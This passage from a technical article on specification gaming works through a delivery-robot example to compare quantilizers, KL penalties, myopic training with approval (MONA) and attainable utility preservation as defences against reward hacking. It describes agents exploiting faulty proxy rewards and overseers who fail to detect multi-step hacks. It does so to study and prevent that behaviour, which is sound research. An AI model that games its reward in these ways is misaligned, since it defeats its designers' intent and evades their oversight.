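All these calculations use the agent's real actions and their effects, so robust reward design helps a designer who slightly overestimates how reliably the agent optimises. It doesn't help one who doesn't know what the agent can reach.

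### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. It takes a reference distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks those actions by the proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution to choose any given action, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the reference's, whatever that harm is.

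Suppose people have steered the delivery robot through 1,000 deliveries. They drove straight down the corridor 900 times and took two extra steps 99 times. Once, somebody bumped the laboratory door and went through. The written reward gives these routes 4, 2 and 8, and the designer would take 5 points off for entering the laboratory:

| Fraction q | Chance of entering the laboratory | Average written reward | Average value to the designer |
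|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 0.1% | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.40 | 3.90 |
| 0.001 (maximises) | 100% | 8.00 | 3.00 |

Moderate values of q do better than either copying or maximising, even though the designer still thinks the door is locked and the reward still has no penalty. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee as the average written reward minus k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the demonstrations. Here k is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, so with q = 0.1 the guarantee is 4.04 − 0.05 = 3.99. The designer gets exactly this amount because the harmful route is the top-ranked one.

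A common objection to quantilizers is that they reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that they restrict an agent's planning everywhere and that their benefits are unlikely to justify their drawbacks. The table suggests a partial reply. The 0.1-quantilizer gives up almost half of the written reward a maximiser earns, but most of that lost reward was never a gain for this designer. The loss would have been real if the written reward had been right. MIRI also describes a variant by Taylor that keeps the agent's impact low only in a chosen domain.

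The guarantee also depends on the reference. If people had gone through the laboratory on a tenth of their deliveries, the 0.1-quantilizer would go there every time. If the designer instead writes the reference from their own model of the building, the laboratory route has a probability of zero and the robot never takes it. This prevents the harm that the designer's false belief would otherwise cause, but it also rules out any useful behavior the designer did not anticipate.

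Repetition weakens the guarantee further. A 1% chance of a visit per delivery becomes a 63% chance of at least one visit in 100 deliveries, which matters if a single visit ruins an experiment. If the robot applied q = 0.1 at each of six steps, instead of once to the whole route, the limit on hidden cost would grow from 10 times to a million times the reference's. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

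Carey's experiments give modest support for quantilizers. In versions of the games Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball with faulty proxies, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the proxy. But they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because it requires a limit on how much the proxy can understate an action's true value.

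A more common way to keep an agent near a reference is to subtract a penalty for departing from it. *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength is hard to judge, especially when the overseer can't detect the hacking. With the usual penalty (λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ), the chance that the delivery robot takes a given route is proportional to the route's reference frequency times e^(return/λ). The robot enters the laboratory on 6% of deliveries at λ = 1 and on 77% at λ = 0.5, but a designer who doesn't know about the laboratory can't tell that the second setting is too weak.

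### Short-sighted training with approval

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tests a different limit, in which the agent learns only from each step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites MONA as evidence that this limit can prevent multi-step reward hacks, including in a programming task where a language model writes tests before the code.

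The method turns the designer's false belief into a safeguard. Suppose the delivery designer approves each action before seeing its result, according to the return they expect to follow. They think pushing the laboratory door will leave the robot at the start with a return of 4 to come, while a step down the corridor will leave it with 5 to come. After the step cost of 1, pushing the door scores 3 and stepping down the corridor scores 4. The robot learns to use the corridor, and the reward at the end of the laboratory route never reinforces pushing the door.

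Performance again falls, because the agent also loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. There is no protection if the harm happens in a single step. Protection is also weaker if the overseer watches the door open before judging, expects a quick delivery and doesn't think about the laboratory.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve later. In a simple form, the agent maximises

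R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the written reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. There are N auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task, and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get on goal i after the action. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

In the example of the box that gets stuck in a corner, a single auxiliary goal could return 1 for having the box back where it started. The agent can still earn that 1 after doing nothing, but not after pushing the box into the corner, so it receives a penalty of λ for the push. If the careful route takes two extra steps with a penalty of 1 each, the agent chooses that route for any λ above 2. The agent calculates the penalty for the push with its own model, so this works even if the designer wrongly believes that the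 box never gets stuck.

The formula gives the delivery robot only a small penalty for crossing the laboratory, because the robot can still do nearly everything it could do before. The method guards against lost or gained options, but the designer may object to the crossing for an unrelated reason. The method would help only if crossing caused lasting damage that affected one of the auxiliary goals.

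Critics also question using inaction as the baseline, because doing nothing is safe for a robot in a corridor but not for a car in moving traffic. The designer can choose another default, such as pulling over, but that choice depends on another belief about what the agent can safely do.

### Matching remedies to beliefs

The table uses the five kinds of belief from the background section. "Partly" means the remedy covers only some errors of that kind, even when its main condition holds.

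| Remedy | Available actions | Effects of actions | Strength of optimisation | Deployment conditions | What the evaluator can see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted reward design | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | The simulator includes the surprise |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | A ranked behaviour shows the surprise |
| Model reconciliation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | The agent knows the designer's model and waits for an answer |
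| Environment design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Someone knows where the models differ, and the change lasts |
| Robust reward design | No | No | Partly | No | No | The agent optimises slightly worse than expected |
| Quantilizers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | The reference behaviour seldom does the harm |
| Short-sighted training with approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | The harm takes several steps, and the first ones look pointless to the overseer |
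| Attainable utility preservation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The harm changes what the agent could do later |
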